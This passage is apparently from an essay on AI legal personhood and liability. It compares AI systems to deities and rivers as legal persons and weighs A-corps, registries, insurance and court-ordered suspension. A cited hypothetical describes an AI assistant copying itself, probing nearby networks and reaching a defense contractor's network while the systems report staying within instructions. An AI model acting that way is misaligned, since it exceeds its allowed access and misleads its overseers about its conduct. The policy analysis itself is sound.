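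The human in control resembles a guardian but has a harder job. Ruth, who looks after the fishing town's record-keeping system, would satisfy the rule only if she could overrule the system and sometimes did. If she signed whatever it proposed, she would not satisfy the rule, but a judge would have trouble telling that from her signatures. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, which raises the same problem as the guardian with no house. They have not worked out how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, which matters a great deal for the Marshall Islands scenario.

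Their broader claim is that almost any right granted to AI systems will lead to more. The Indian cases partly support this. Deities became legal persons so that managers could not steal temple land, but by 2018 a lawyer was arguing in the Supreme Court that the god Ayyappan had constitutional rights. The Uttarakhand judges extended personhood from two rivers to meadows and waterfalls within ten days. However, Justice Chandrachud rejected the argument about Ayyappan, the Supreme Court stayed the ruling on the two rivers, and the Madras judges later gave the Tamirabarani river only one right. Judges can limit the expansion if they insist on a purpose for each right. Hoel would probably reply that AI systems, unlike deities, can argue for their own rights at length.

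### The case for a visible target

The best argument on the other side is that today's victims may be unable to find anyone to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his home has been using a defense contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, the companies' systems all report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved the connection.

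Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity for such cases, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI systems run it, but humans must own it, and their identities are public. Each A-corp holds a digital certificate, which works something like an unforgeable signature, and only actions signed with it legally count as the A-corp's. The AI manager can grant limited permissions, for example letting one copy read the network settings and another spend up to $100. Each action leaves a record that investigators can trace to the A-corp and its owner, without having to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

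The A-corp is also supposed to influence the AI systems themselves. Whatever a system is trying to do, it needs money and computing power, which it would hold through the A-corp under this scheme. A judgment against the A-corp would take some of these away, so a competent system would avoid causing harm even if it did not care about the law. The system would have to pursue its goals consistently, but it would not need to have feelings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* similarly treats personhood as a way to create a target "individual" that can be sanctioned.

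This is a serious answer to the first of the three questions but a less convincing one to the second. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability because it would encourage people to register their agents, and because making owners pay for harm they could not practically have prevented would not change their behavior. The second reason is a good one for not taking Paul's house, but it does not explain why Dana should bear the loss. Arbel and colleagues do expect courts to hold owners personally liable if they put too little capital into the A-corp, mix its money with their own or use it for fraud, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

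They also think that owners will not multiply A-corps endlessly, because each one costs money to register and fund, and because splitting a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Zucca assumes instead that forming an AI entity costs almost nothing. The AT&T example also offers little reassurance to people who are not customers. Customers like to deal with one familiar company, which discourages splitting, but a fish farmer downstream has no such influence. Much would depend on how much capital the law required of each A-corp and whether it combined those with the same owner.

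The certificate would also do less in a case like Dana's, because a valve opens for anyone who sends the right command, whereas a bank can refuse an unsigned payment. Arbel and colleagues recognize that a registry used only by willing traders would not protect strangers, and say the law should eventually require any agent acting in public to have an A-corp. They would require businesses to check for one, and perhaps make those that didn't share the liability. To cover a case like Dana's, equipment such as valves would also have to be built to check.

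In practice she would not need the certificate, because she can see the greenhouse from her fish ponds. A registry is most useful for agents that nobody admits to owning, and those are the ones least likely to register. Supporters can fairly reply that registering other agents would make the unregistered ones easier to spot, just as a car without a license plate stands out because other cars have them.

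### Which remedies have a record?

Setting money aside in advance has the best record of the usual remedies. The lender at Dacca collected from the rents of the idol's land after the shebait had wasted its income. A Kerala court made an insurer pay the artist injured by a temple elephant, though that took eighteen years. Neither ruling required deities to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. The Whanganui River's fund is meant mainly for grants, not compensation.

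For a single accident like Dana's, compulsory insurance would do more than any of the four regimes. If a $10 million spill has a one in 2,000 chance of happening each year, its average cost is $5,000 a year, and an insurer might cover it for $8,000 a year. Insurance fails in Zucca's bad year, when every policy pays out at once, so the developer would need its own capital for that.

An AI system's guardian could be independent of its developer, but the cases mostly show what happens when guardians are not independent. Dwarkanath Shee would have had to sue himself, and the Ganga's lawyer worked for the government that opposed the river's legal status. The judge in the Shee case appointed a representative with no stake in the endowment, and the Whanganui has one guardian whom the government did not nominate. These arrangements are sensible, but they don't prove that independent guardians do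 the job well.

A guardian's independence from the laboratory could help Dana a lot if a defective model made the estate liable to her for $10 million. The estate might then have its own claim against the laboratory. A guardian paid by the laboratory would be slow to bring that claim, but an independent one would have every reason to, because the money would save the estate and let Dana collect in full.

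Public registers have been slow to work, and only for recording who owns land. In Madhya Pradesh, complaints about temple land registered and sold under individual names began by 1969, but the Supreme Court confirmed only in 2021 that the owner's column should name the deity alone. A correct entry protects a buyer who checks it before paying. After an accident, the injured person can use a register to find out whom to sue, but it doesn't give the defendant money to pay damages. The river cases add little, though New Zealand publishes the names of the people who represent Taranaki Maunga.

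Letting outsiders sue has a mixed record. Yasodanandan got the Kanpur deity's house back, while Anupama lost her family idol's case after repeated delays. Both sued to protect a deity from its manager or the people he dealt with, not on behalf of anyone the deity had hurt. Victims of AI systems can already sue in their own names, so it would be more useful to let people go to court before harm occurs. For example, a neighbor who had noticed two small spills could then ask a judge to order a lock on the valve. Spain's law on the Mar Menor similarly lets anyone go to court for the lagoon, but it protects the lagoon itself, whereas here neighbors would need protection from the AI agent.

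Indian judges can remove a manager but have often preferred milder remedies. At Dakor the shevaks kept their positions, and at Kanpur the Supreme Court let a worshipper sue partly because replacing the manager would have taken too long. In New Zealand the government and the tribes can remove a river guardian only if both agree. These procedures are too slow for software that can repeat a mistake within seconds, and removing Paul would not by itself change what the agent does.

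That would require a court to be able to stop the agent. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that personhood would not prevent this. They consider the hardest case under American law, a future AI system with the same fundamental rights as a human being. They think permanently deleting such a system might be unlawful, but that in almost every situation that matters for safety, the law would allow a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its current state. They also call for periodic or continual safety review of the suspension. An agent with only a deity's property rights would have an even weaker objection. So a judge could order Paul, or whoever replaced him, to suspend the greenhouse agent until somebody had fixed the valve. If the agent runs on a rented model, Paul can cut off its access to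 the greenhouse, but only the laboratory can correct the model that other greenhouses are using.
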